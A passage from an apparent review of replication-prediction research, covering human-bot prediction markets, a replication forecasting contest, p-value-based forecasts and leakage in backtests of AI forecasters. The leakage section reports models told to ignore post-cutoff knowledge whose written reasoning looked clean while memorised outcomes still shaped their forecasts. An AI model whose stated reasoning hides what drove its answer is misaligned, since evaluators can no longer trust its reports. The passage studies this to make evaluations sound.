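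The hybrid looks better in the AUC column. In the three fields with all three kinds of market, it ranked claims better than the bots did, and possibly better than people did. Its prices were too high, averaging 0.70 on those 15 claims, of which 8 replicated. A funder choosing which studies to repeat might still find the ranking useful, although an AUC based on 15 claims is very uncertain.

### What 30 claims can show

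The 30 claims are too few to rank the three kinds of market. The bots and the hybrid predicted different outcomes for only five claims, and the bots were right on three. People and the hybrid differed on six of their 15 shared claims, and people were right on four. If one or two replications had turned out differently, the order would have changed. Even in psychology, where people had a large lead, more than half of the gap comes from a single claim that failed to replicate, which people priced at 0.17 and the hybrid at 0.57.

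Across all 30 claims, the hybrid's mean absolute error was 0.016 lower than the bots'. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about −0.04 to 0.07, so the hybrid could be slightly worse or noticeably better. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.016 would take roughly 650 claims, more than twice as many as SCORE replicated. PREreview criticised the team for publishing no confidence intervals and for treating differences as small as 0.003 as meaningful.

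However, the experiment can rule out a big success. If hybrid markets of this design were right 80% of the time, they would get 16 or fewer of 30 claims right in only about one in a thousand experiments. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation for the bots' failure to doubt any claim, since 13 of the 30 did not replicate.

The test can't be repeated directly because the SCORE outcomes are now public and new traders could look them up. A replication would need new claims, and the team would have to release its settings and trading records.

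### What the traders said

In a survey after the markets closed, most participants said they had relied on their own beliefs about whether a claim would replicate, and many had bought contracts that looked cheap given those beliefs. Some followed price trends. A few traded tactically, for example by selling as soon as they were in profit. Several had no clear strategy or were confused. In several markets, a fair number of people made no trades. The team did not report how many people answered the survey.

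All eight people interviewed from the earlier hybrid markets judged papers by their methods, sample size and p-values, and six said that the journal's reputation affected their forecasts. Sample size, p-value and journal are also among the bots' 41 features, so the bots already used some of the same information. They lacked judgement about whether a paper's idea was plausible or its sample diverse enough for the question.

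All eight also said that the bots had no effect on their decisions, because they knew nothing about how the bots worked. But several had changed their minds when prices moved against them. One participant wrote down an estimate before each market opened, then began to doubt some of those estimates when prices drifted the other way. If bots caused the drift, they influenced that participant unnoticed. A hybrid price can then count the bots' estimates twice, once through their own trades and again through the trades of people they influenced.

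### How much money and speed to give the bots

In 2022, Chakravorti and colleagues left open whether bots and people should start with the same cash and how fast bots should be allowed to trade. They simulated 441 combinations of settings, and on the replication data neither the bots' starting cash nor their arrival rate had a clear effect on accuracy. The liquidity parameter b mattered more, and low values worked better. But the bots in these simulations traded only with one another, and cash matters more when one group has plenty of it and the other has little.

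Suppose "will replicate" trades at 0.70 in a market with b = 100, and several bots value it at 0.80. A researcher who has spotted a fatal flaw spends all 25 dollars on "will not replicate", which buys about 67 contracts and lowers the price of "will replicate" to about 0.55. Because that price is well below the bots' valuation, they buy 67 "will replicate" contracts over the next few minutes for about 42 dollars, and the price returns to 0.70. The researcher has no money left, and the final price does not reflect the flaw. One bot with 500 dollars could reverse about 12 such trades.

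Changing b would not solve the problem, because it would change the effect of the bots' purchases as much as the researcher's. The outcome depends on how much each side can spend and how long it keeps trading.

In a market without spending limits, mistaken bots with plenty of cash would attract informed traders. The bots would hold down the price of "will not replicate", and sceptics could keep buying it until the bots ran out of money. The 25-dollar limit prevented this. It kept the experiment affordable, but it also stopped well-informed people from betting more on a strong opinion than a weak one would justify.

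The results show some signs of this effect. The people-only markets correctly priced four failed claims below 0.5, at 0.43, 0.43, 0.17 and 0.46. The hybrid markets wrongly priced the same claims above 0.5, at 0.68, 0.59, 0.57 and 0.59. The team does not report how it divided people between the two kinds of market, so differences between the traders may explain part of the gap.

The hybrid price did not always stay close to the bots' price, though. In marketing, the bots alone priced one claim at 0.76, but the hybrid market priced it at 0.35. The claim replicated, so the human traders had moved the price in the wrong direction. Without a record of individual trades, nobody can tell why they moved the price away from the bots' in this case but not in others.

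An operator could give the two groups equal total budgets, but that would be crude when many of the people barely trade. The operator could also base each bot's cash on its past results, so that bots that lose money in one market have less influence in the next. Training already works a little like this, because the evolutionary algorithm deletes losing bots, but in the live markets every surviving bot got the same 500 dollars. The bots could also trade first and then stop, leaving people to correct the price, although a poor opening price could still sway them.

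The operator could also keep the groups apart and average their prices. On the 15 shared claims, a plain average of the bot-only and people-only prices has a Brier score of 0.239, compared with 0.258 for the hybrid. (If the disputed sociology price should be 0.77, the average scores 0.223.) Fifteen claims are too few to establish that averaging is better, but it is simpler and prevents bots from reversing people's price corrections. However, people and bots can no longer respond to each other's trades, which was the main reason to put them in one market.

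Research on financial exchanges suggests that speed can matter as much as money. The UK's Government Office for Science describes a "robot phase transition", a speed above which people can no longer take part and programs trade only with one another. Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the "Robot Phase Transition" in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, found supporting evidence in laboratory markets, although the effect grew gradually with the robots' speed.

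Other laboratory studies compared how people and programs fared. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) found that trading programs outperformed people when each side of the market had equal numbers of both, but warned of pitfalls in programs that put speed first. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) found that programs posting standing offers made the market as a whole better off, but the gain went to the programs rather than to human traders.

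People can always trade in an LMSR market, even when fast bots are present, but the bots can still take the easy profits first. At every event in the 2023 experiment, at least half the participants made no profit in the market that counted.

### Language models as trading partners

Language-model traders might work better with human traders than the Penn State bots did, but no published experiment appears to have put them in a research-claim market with people. The closest recent work combines people and language models outside a market, with mixed results.

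*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) tested 78 people in teams of three, 14 teams with access to a language model and 12 without. Some people adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used the model to check a guess they had already made, and others worked through the problem with it. People's existing skills predicted accuracy, but the model's benchmark scores did not. People chose how to use the model, so the study can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of skill.

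*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) averaged forecasts of new ventures' success that experts and language models had made independently. No pairing of a person with a model outperformed the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone. People and models might do better if they responded to each other while forecasting.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains how both results could hold. The gain from combining forecasters depends on both how good each one is and how much their errors differ, so a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the rest. Researchers would then add value to a hybrid market by disagreeing with the bots when the bots are wrong. In the 2023 experiment, the bots had enough money to cancel the effect of those disagreements on prices.

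## The Center for Open Science contest to predict replications, 2025–2026

Budgets, trading speed and liquidity affect market prices, so an inaccurate price doesn't prove that the forecasts behind it were inaccurate. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest that tested forecasts without trading. Teams gave each research claim a probability of replicating, and the lowest Brier score won. Prizes ranged from $3,375 to $15,000. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, supported the contest, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Launched*.

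### How the contest worked

Teams could use any automated method, including language models, agents built on them and older kinds of machine learning. For training, the Center for Open Science gave them outcomes of earlier replications from a public database of more than 3,000. The first batch contained 300 outcomes, according to the contest's rules page, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

For each test claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the claim and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One example in the center's report on round 1, *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), is the claim that people who saw more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time, with a p-value of 0.006. Teams could also use the full papers, which the Penn State bots could not read.

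The claims in rounds 1 and 2 came from SCORE. Teams couldn't look up the outcomes, which were not yet public. The claims in round 3 came from a separate project on health behaviour. Teams forecast 46 of them, and the center scored the 41 whose replications were complete.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
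| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth of claims minus that of the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, every team did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 but better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which score about 0.33 on average. About half of the claims replicated, whether a team had given them a high or low probability.

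In round 2, 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2, and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been 55% accurate in round 2, about eight percentage points below the median.

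In round 3, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones. Scores varied much more than in round 2, and several teams did badly.

### What improved and what slipped

The Brier score separates into three parts, which show why the results changed:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

The calculation groups the claims by the probability the forecaster gave. Let r be the share of all claims that replicated. For each group, let s be the share that replicated and f the forecast. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), discrimination is the average of (s − r)² over all claims, and calibration error is the average of (f − s)² over all claims.

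The Center for Open Science puts the uncertainty at 0.249, 0.247 and 0.249 in the three rounds, so the task was about equally hard each time. In round 1 there was almost no discrimination to subtract, so any variation in the forecasts made the score worse by adding calibration error. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing about the claims and gives 0.7 to half of them and 0.3 to the rest scores about 0.29.

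The published replication rates allow a rough estimate of discrimination in the later rounds. Taken as one group, the middle three-fifths of claims must have replicated at about the average rate in both rounds, which puts discrimination at about 0.020 in round 2 and 0.010 in round 3. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with that much discrimination would have scored about 0.23 in round 2 and 0.24 in round 3. Differences within the groups would improve these scores a little.

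Calibration also improved in round 2, but the forecasts were still too extreme. Claims with forecasts below 0.3 replicated more often than forecast, and claims with forecasts above 0.9 replicated less often. Forecasts for claims that failed overlapped heavily with forecasts for claims that replicated. According to the Center for Open Science, forecasts centred on about 0.5 for claims that failed and a little below 0.6 for claims that replicated. If a market opened at 0.50, a typical system from round 2 would have had no reason to bet against a typical claim that failed.

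In round 3, calibration worsened, especially among the highest forecasts, where far fewer claims replicated than the teams expected. The center suggests that teams may have anchored on the replication rates of the earlier rounds, which were up to about ten percentage points higher than the rate in round 3. If all forecasts are ten points too high, that adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the Brier score. By the rough estimate above, this would cancel the gain from discrimination in round 3.

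Anchoring would affect all the forecasts, though, and the largest errors were among the highest ones. The contest's incentives may have contributed. Only the top three teams won money, so a team that expected to finish in the middle with a safe forecast had reason to gamble on bolder probabilities. A market discourages this, because traders can expect to lose money on contracts they buy at prices above their own estimates.

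### How much fresh outcomes helped

Between rounds 1 and 2, the center released the outcomes of the 132 claims from round 1 for teams to train on. Forecasts improved in round 2, but the contest had no control group without the new data, so the improvement may also have come from teams having more time or from the release of better language models. New teams can't explain the gain, because eight of the 15 teams had also taken part in round 1, and all eight went from above 0.25 to below it.

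Still, the new data probably mattered. Answering 0.52 every time in round 1 scores almost the same as answering 0.50, so knowing the overall replication rate would have helped very little. The teams must have learned something about which claims replicate. The first training set came from older replication projects, while the round 1 outcomes came from the same programme as the round 2 test claims. When the source changed again in round 3, performance slipped.

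The bot-only markets had a similar problem. They did well on papers from the projects that supplied their training data but poorly on SCORE claims. An operator who relies on AI traders would therefore need new replications regularly in each field, and would have reason to trust prices in a new field less until some contracts there had settled.

### The best of three submissions

Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and the center's charts show only each team's best set. This explains why every team got below 0.25 in round 2 according to the center's blog posts, while "nearly all" models did according to its preprint.

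Picking the best set after the outcomes are known makes every team look better than it is, especially when there are few claims. Suppose a team guesses at random, submitting three unrelated sets that each give 0.6 to a random half of the claims and 0.4 to the others. A set scores below 0.25 if more than 55% of its guesses are on the right side. With 41 claims, a single set does this about 27% of the time, and at least one of the three does about 60% of the time. With 130 claims, the figures are about 13% and 33%.

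Eight of 15 teams scoring below 0.25 in round 3 is not much better than luck would produce. Luck alone would put about four teams below 0.25 if each team's three sets were nearly identical, and about nine if the sets were unrelated. The gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated claims is better evidence of skill, but in a round of 41 claims the top and bottom fifths contain only about eight claims each, and the gap is also calculated from each team's best set.

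Luck is a very poor explanation for the results of round 2, where all 15 teams succeeded on more than three times as many claims. The preprint describes the top models as "in line with or ahead of" earlier efforts to predict these claims, "depending on the comparison set". That is encouraging, but SCORE's own machine systems were easy to beat, and the top models were the best of dozens of submissions.

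The center wants models that consistently score below 0.20 before it treats automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research. To reach 0.20 given the uncertainty in round 2, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would need discrimination of about 0.047, more than twice the estimate for that round. If the middle three-fifths of claims replicated at the average rate, about 89% of the top fifth and only 21% of the bottom fifth would have to replicate. Andrew Tyner, a research scientist at the center, told The New York Times in April 2026 that machine predictions of replication were "still not that impressive", though he thought there might be something in them.

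It isn't yet clear what the successful teams did differently, including whether reading the papers with a language model helped or whether their success came mostly from simpler statistics. The rules require every team to publish its forecasts and methods at the end of the contest, but no description of the winning systems appears to be public. The center has promised a fuller analysis in autumn 2026, with a comparison to the SCORE systems.

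### A forecast from the p-value alone

Simple statistical methods are strong competitors. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) forecast replications from the original p-value and an estimate of how large real effects usually are in the field. They call this forecast "predictive power". Ordinary statistical power is a study's chance of detecting a real effect of an assumed size, whereas predictive power averages that chance over all the effect sizes that could have produced the published result.

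The method starts with z, the true effect divided by the study's standard error. Estimates of z vary by chance around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so a replication with the same sample size reaches significance in the right direction with probability 1 − Φ(1.96 − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because z is unknown, Vu and Faridani calculate how likely each value is, given the study's p-value and the distribution of true effects in the field, and average the replication probability over those values.

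Suppose that in some field 80% of studies have a tiny true effect (z = 0.5) and 20% have a large one (z = 2.8). Replications of the same size would succeed 7% of the time for the tiny effects and 80% of the time for the large ones. A study that reports p = 0.05 has roughly a one-in-three chance of having a large effect, because tiny effects are so much more common, so the forecast chance of replication is about 30%. If the study reports p = 0.001, a large effect is more than 90% likely, and the forecast rises to about 74%.

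The distribution of true effects has to come from data. Vu and Faridani used estimates from published results in each field, with a correction for journals' preference for significant findings. They needed no replication outcomes to make their forecasts, only to test them. Their main estimates for a replication of the same size as the original are:

| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Social science experiments |
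|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Most replications use larger samples than the originals and therefore succeed more often. To compare their forecasts with human prediction markets, Vu and Faridani adjusted for the sample sizes that the replicators' rules implied. Both sets of forecasts were available for 70 studies. These are the Brier scores:

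| Field | Human markets | p-value forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| All, with equal weight for each field | 0.220 | 0.216 |

It is fairer to call this result a tie than to say, as the paper's abstract does, that the p-value forecast outperformed prediction markets. A gap of 0.004 over 70 studies is negligible, and the economics project repeated only 18 studies and the social science project 21. The tie is still remarkable, because the p-value forecast takes almost no work and the markets needed dozens of researchers trading on each claim. The forecast was also well calibrated, while the market prices were somewhat too optimistic.

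Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) had reported that two cruder methods, its own index and the rule that findings with p-values below 0.005 will replicate, did nearly as well as markets, though both were often wrong. Altmejd and colleagues also tested their statistical model on a replication project not used in training and predicted 71% of outcomes correctly, which partly answers the doubts about cross-validation.

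Vu and Faridani checked the p-value forecast against laboratory experiments and similar studies. They also estimated replication probabilities for economic studies that use observational data, but had no replications to test those estimates against. Many SCORE claims are of that kind, and no one appears to have published a test of the method on the contest's claims.

### What an AI trader would have to add

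An AI trader that relied on the p-value could still make money in a badly designed market. Under the LMSR, a trader who moves the price of "will replicate" from p0 to p1 gains b·ln(p1/p0) if the claim replicates and b·ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it doesn't (negative values are losses).

For an economics finding with p = 0.05 and a replication of the same size, the forecast is 0.25. If the market opens at 0.50 with b = 100, a bot that pushes the price down to 0.25 gains 40.5 if the replication fails and loses 69.3 if it succeeds. If 0.25 is the right probability, the bot gains about 13 on average. The operator pays for that gain, even though anyone could have looked up the forecast for free.

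The operator can avoid this by opening the market at 0.25, which leaves the bot nothing to gain. To profit, a trader then needs information that the p-value does not contain. If an AI trader reads the paper and correctly concludes that the probability is 0.45, it can expect to gain about 9 by moving the price there. If the probability is actually 0.25, it can expect to lose about 9 on the same trade. The trader's profit over many claims therefore measures how much it adds to the forecast from the p-value alone.

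There is evidence that traders in the human replication markets knew things that the p-value did not capture, but also failed to use the p-value fully, even though they could see it. Gordon (2019), who worked on those markets, compared statistical models of replication outcomes by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra variables, with lower scores being better. A model with only the market price scored 114, one with only the p-value scored 131, and one with both scored 105. Twardy (2021), who also worked on the project, noted that simple models based on p-values or on the text of a paper did nearly as well as markets but made "different predictions". He thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible, but neither the later human markets nor the typical contest entry came close.

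Besides the p-value, an AI trader could consider whether the finding is plausible, whether later studies support it, whether the design has a flaw and how closely the replication copies the original. Altmejd and colleagues found that simple effects replicate more often than interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A language model can usually tell the two apart from the text. People may have used knowledge like this in the social science markets, where they beat the p-value forecast.

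The contest could show whether AI forecasters already use such information. The center gave teams the p-values for many of the claims, so some of the gain in round 2 may have come from learning how much weight to give them. Repeating Gordon's comparison on the contest's 303 scored claims would settle this, first with the p-value forecast alone and then with each team's probabilities added. If the fit barely improved, those systems would be of no use as traders in a market that opened at the p-value forecast.

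## Testing AI forecasters on old results and on results not yet published

The Center for Open Science contest was fair because nobody could look up the outcomes, but the center needed most of a year to score 303 claims. A backtest is much faster because it scores a forecaster on questions that already have answers. Researchers have completed thousands of replications, so a team could test a new AI forecaster in an afternoon. The danger is leakage, in which the answer reaches the forecaster through its training data, a search or the question itself. The forecaster then looks better than it will be in a live market, where there is no answer to find.

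### How answers leak

Language models learn from text written up to a certain date, the training cutoff. If a replication came out before then, the model may have learned the result from the replication report or from later text that mentions it, such as a textbook chapter or a blog post.

Even a vague memory of a result can distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the forecast the model would make without it to the true outcome. Under this assumption, leakage removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a probability of 0.70 to a finding that failed, for a squared error of 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.35, the squared error drops by three-quarters, to 0.12.

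By the same formula, leakage distorts test results most for outcomes that surprised people and received a lot of coverage. Famous findings that failed to replicate fit both descriptions. Even if a model's training data doesn't include the replication, it may include dozens of articles that cite the finding as an example of what went wrong in psychology. The model's low forecast would then reflect the finding's reputation after the failure, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

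Web search can also reveal the outcome to a model. Testers often let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that these restrictions are unreliable. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from before that month. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize. Later information also affects how search engines rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Similarly, a search for an old psychology finding might put its early critics at the top because readers now look for them.

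The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a tester asks whether any replication of a finding will succeed by 2030, but includes only questions that have already settled, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be final before 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues were trivial for similar reasons. Questions written from news reports can be too easy as well, because news reports cover events that happened more than events that didn't. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. A tester who collected replications from news stories would probably gather too many dramatic failures, and a model that always answered "fails" would do well.

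Leaked information can also distort comparisons with human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that human forecasts are often online, so a model that matches them may have copied them. For example, the prices from the early replication markets are in published papers, and a model that did as well as those markets on the same 104 findings might only be repeating their prices.

### Why instructions to forget do not work

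Some testers leave the old questions in and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and gave them 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 of the questions had settled before any of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest settled after all of them. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

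The models did much better on the old questions, with an average Brier score of 0.11 compared with 0.24 on the new ones. People found the two sets about equally hard, with Metaculus forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scoring 0.232 and 0.243. The instruction closed only 48% of the models' gap. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, which famous replications resemble more. The difference is probably because elections and wars receive so much coverage that models learn the outcomes thoroughly.

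A model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it used information it was told to ignore. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and openly cited ratifications it was supposed to know nothing about. But Gemini Pro gave a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 a probability of 0.04, after suggesting 10–20% as a rough starting point from past wars. Its reasoning cited nothing forbidden, so a reader can't tell whether it lowered the number because of legitimate evidence or because it remembered the outcome. Models trained to reason at length had 98.8% clean reasoning but a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067), so the instruction changed what they wrote without stopping the information from affecting their forecasts.

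### Detecting leakage and measuring it

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that settled before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can raise false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that settled after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters, because their background knowledge was fresher for events soon after their cutoffs. That advantage is legitimate and fades with time. Equal scores before and after a cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either, because leakage could be hiding worse performance on the earlier questions.

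Some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from fresher background knowledge. But they found that GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 right at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Background knowledge goes stale gradually, so sudden jumps at different dates suggest that the models had memorised answers.

Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for this kind of jump, or comparing the model with a second one that has a different cutoff and could not have seen the answers. To test these methods, they planted leakage. They trained two copies of one model on 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's articles stated the outcomes. One article per question improved the first copy's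 Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 articles by 0.063. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 64 articles improved it by 0.128.

These effects are large, since by a rough estimate discrimination contributed only about 0.02 in round 2 of the Center for Open Science contest. If each replication in a backtest had left a few news stories in the training data, leakage could produce as large a gain as the contest teams achieved.

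Small leaks are also hard to find in commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models from other companies and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 when they compared it with forecasts that older models in its family had made in real time. However, the tests on the four models could miss leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, so a model could pass with leakage several times larger than the skill in question.

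Published training cutoffs are not exact. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. It did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, although this may have been a guess based on earlier news of a planned visit. They advise leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the events used for testing.

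#### Recall probes and disguised studies

A recall probe asks the model for a result without giving it what it needs to work the result out. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had AI agents reanalyse SCORE studies. As a probe, it gave an agent a paper's reference and claim but no data, and asked for the effect size. Any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure counted as possible contamination, and the main results changed little when the researchers accounted for these cases. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can repeat the analyses of astrophysics papers, removed the tools for running code and made the models guess. It reported a memorisation rate below 9% but noted that the true rate could be higher.

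Both probes check whether a model remembers the original result, but a replication market needs to check whether it remembers the replication. Lucky guesses are also a bigger problem when the outcome is yes or no. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. A model whose training text ended in 2011 still had an AUC of 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. Six of seven modern models beat a comparison model trained only on text from before each date, so they probably remembered something. But part of any score above 0.5 comes from general expectations about the period.

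Many psychology findings from around 2008 failed to replicate, so a model might also guess that a particular one did. Knowing this pattern would help in a live market, so a tester shouldn't count it as leakage. The test should compare the model's recall with the predictions of a simple rule based on field and year.

Testers can also disguise a study by removing names and dates. If the forecasts get worse, the model may have been relying on memory. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Glasserman and Lin in which hiding company names in news headlines improved a GPT model's trading results, even for the period its training covered, because the names had distracted the model more than they had helped it. Disguising a study also removes information that a forecaster could fairly use, such as which laboratory ran it, and an unusual design may identify the study anyway.

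### A warning from 14 studies

A backtest can be misleading for reasons other than leakage. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 14 studies from a replication project called Many Labs 2. Nine of the studies had replicated. One of the 14 found that people are more willing to cross town for a 20-dollar discount on a cheap item than on an expensive one. The researchers asked each model to answer each study's questions as a participant would, collected 1,000 answers for each version of the experiment, and ran the usual statistical tests. They predicted that a study would replicate if the simulated participants showed a significant effect in the original direction.

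Saynova and colleagues report a best F1 of 77%, for a small open model called Mistral 7B. F1 combines precision, the share of "replicates" predictions that were right, and recall, the share of replicating studies that the method found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score is easy to reach because the positive class is "replicates". A forecaster who answered "replicates" for all 14 studies would have a precision of 9/14 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 78%.

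Mistral produced usable answers for only 11 of the studies at that setting. Its precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.71 imply that 7 of the 11 had replicated, and that the method identified 5 of them and wrongly labeled one failed study as replicating. Always answering "replicates" on those 11 also gives an F1 of 78%. The method got 8 of the 11 right, compared with 7 for the constant answer.

The 77% is also the highest score among many combinations of model and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), except for two that reached 80% on only five studies. At low temperatures the simulated participants often gave nearly identical answers, which made the test impossible to run, counted as a failed replication, or produced implausibly large effects. The largest was 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.0. Many Labs 2 published its results in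 2018, years before any of these models came out, so the models may also have scored higher because they had seen the results in training.

The method rarely predicted that a failed study would replicate, but only five studies had failed, and larger tests of simulated participants are less encouraging. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. At that rate, a trader couldn't rely on them to identify claims that will fail.

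### Forecasting economics experiments before the results appear

The safest test uses studies whose results were not public when the model's training ended. Economists often register a trial before running it, publishing a description of the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the economist Eva Vivalt (2026) gave such descriptions to language models and asked them to predict the results.

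Vivalt found 39 suitable papers that first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them reporting randomised trials. They covered subjects such as AI tutoring, tax appeals, job search and savings in Kenya. One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote forecasting questions from the registrations without seeing the papers, and another, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed the questions. A typical question was how much a group of pricing treatments would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something, in percentage points. Vivalt then matched the questions to published results and converted the effects to standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so that she could compare a change in test scores with a change in spending.

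Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions remained, and they came from 36 papers. Most of the rest had no matching result in the paper, or none that could be converted. The forecasts therefore cover outcomes that researchers described clearly in advance and then reported, which may be the easiest to predict.

#### Safeguards

The models had no web access or other tools, and each forecast only papers that appeared after its stated cutoff. Vivalt also searched for earlier signs of each paper's results and dropped the whole paper if she found any. Some findings had come out in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or remarks to journalists well before the paper. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers but did recall some from papers she had already excluded.

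Comparing models with different cutoffs gives the strongest evidence against leakage. The table shows the average squared error, in SD units, on 862 questions from 21 papers that appeared in May 2026 or later, with each paper weighted equally.

| Forecast | Latest training data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
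| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |

Astra's cutoff was the day before its test window opened, without the gap that Paleka and colleagues advise. But Opus 4.6 did almost as well, and its training data ended at least eight months before any of these papers appeared. If leakage explained Astra's accuracy, Opus 4.6 should have done much worse.

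Five papers' registrations included results from pilot studies, which are fair evidence but make the task easier. When Vivalt removed papers with pilot results, only 251 of the 862 questions remained. Astra's error on those rose to 0.023, still well below the 0.038 from using the average of the other papers as the forecast.

#### How good the forecasts were

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for the average of the other papers. Part of the error is noise in the studies themselves. For questions with enough information to subtract that noise, the mean squared error was 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for the average.

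Those are weak comparisons, though, because an economist would look up earlier studies of the same treatment. Vivalt tried to approximate this with an older collection of development studies, predicting each paper's results from the other papers on the same treatment and outcome. After she rescaled the old effects to match the size of the new ones, this method's mean squared error was 0.035, which was not significantly different from Astra's (p = 0.12). No people forecast the same questions, so the study cannot show that AI forecasters beat economists.

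The 862 questions also provide less evidence than 862 independent questions would, because errors on questions about the same trial tend to be correlated. Questions about a few papers accounted for most of the total error.

The models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and five of the six models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65% of results. Wider ranges usually went with larger errors, so the width of a range was often a sign of how hard the result was to predict.

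The forecasts were slightly too large. Vivalt's fitted lines for the three newest models had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90. If those lines predict results from forecasts, a forecast of 0.20 SD went with an average result of about 0.17 or 0.18 SD.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine learning allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run new experiments cheaply and know that no result existed beforehand. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can tell which ideas are worth testing. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs, detecting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares.

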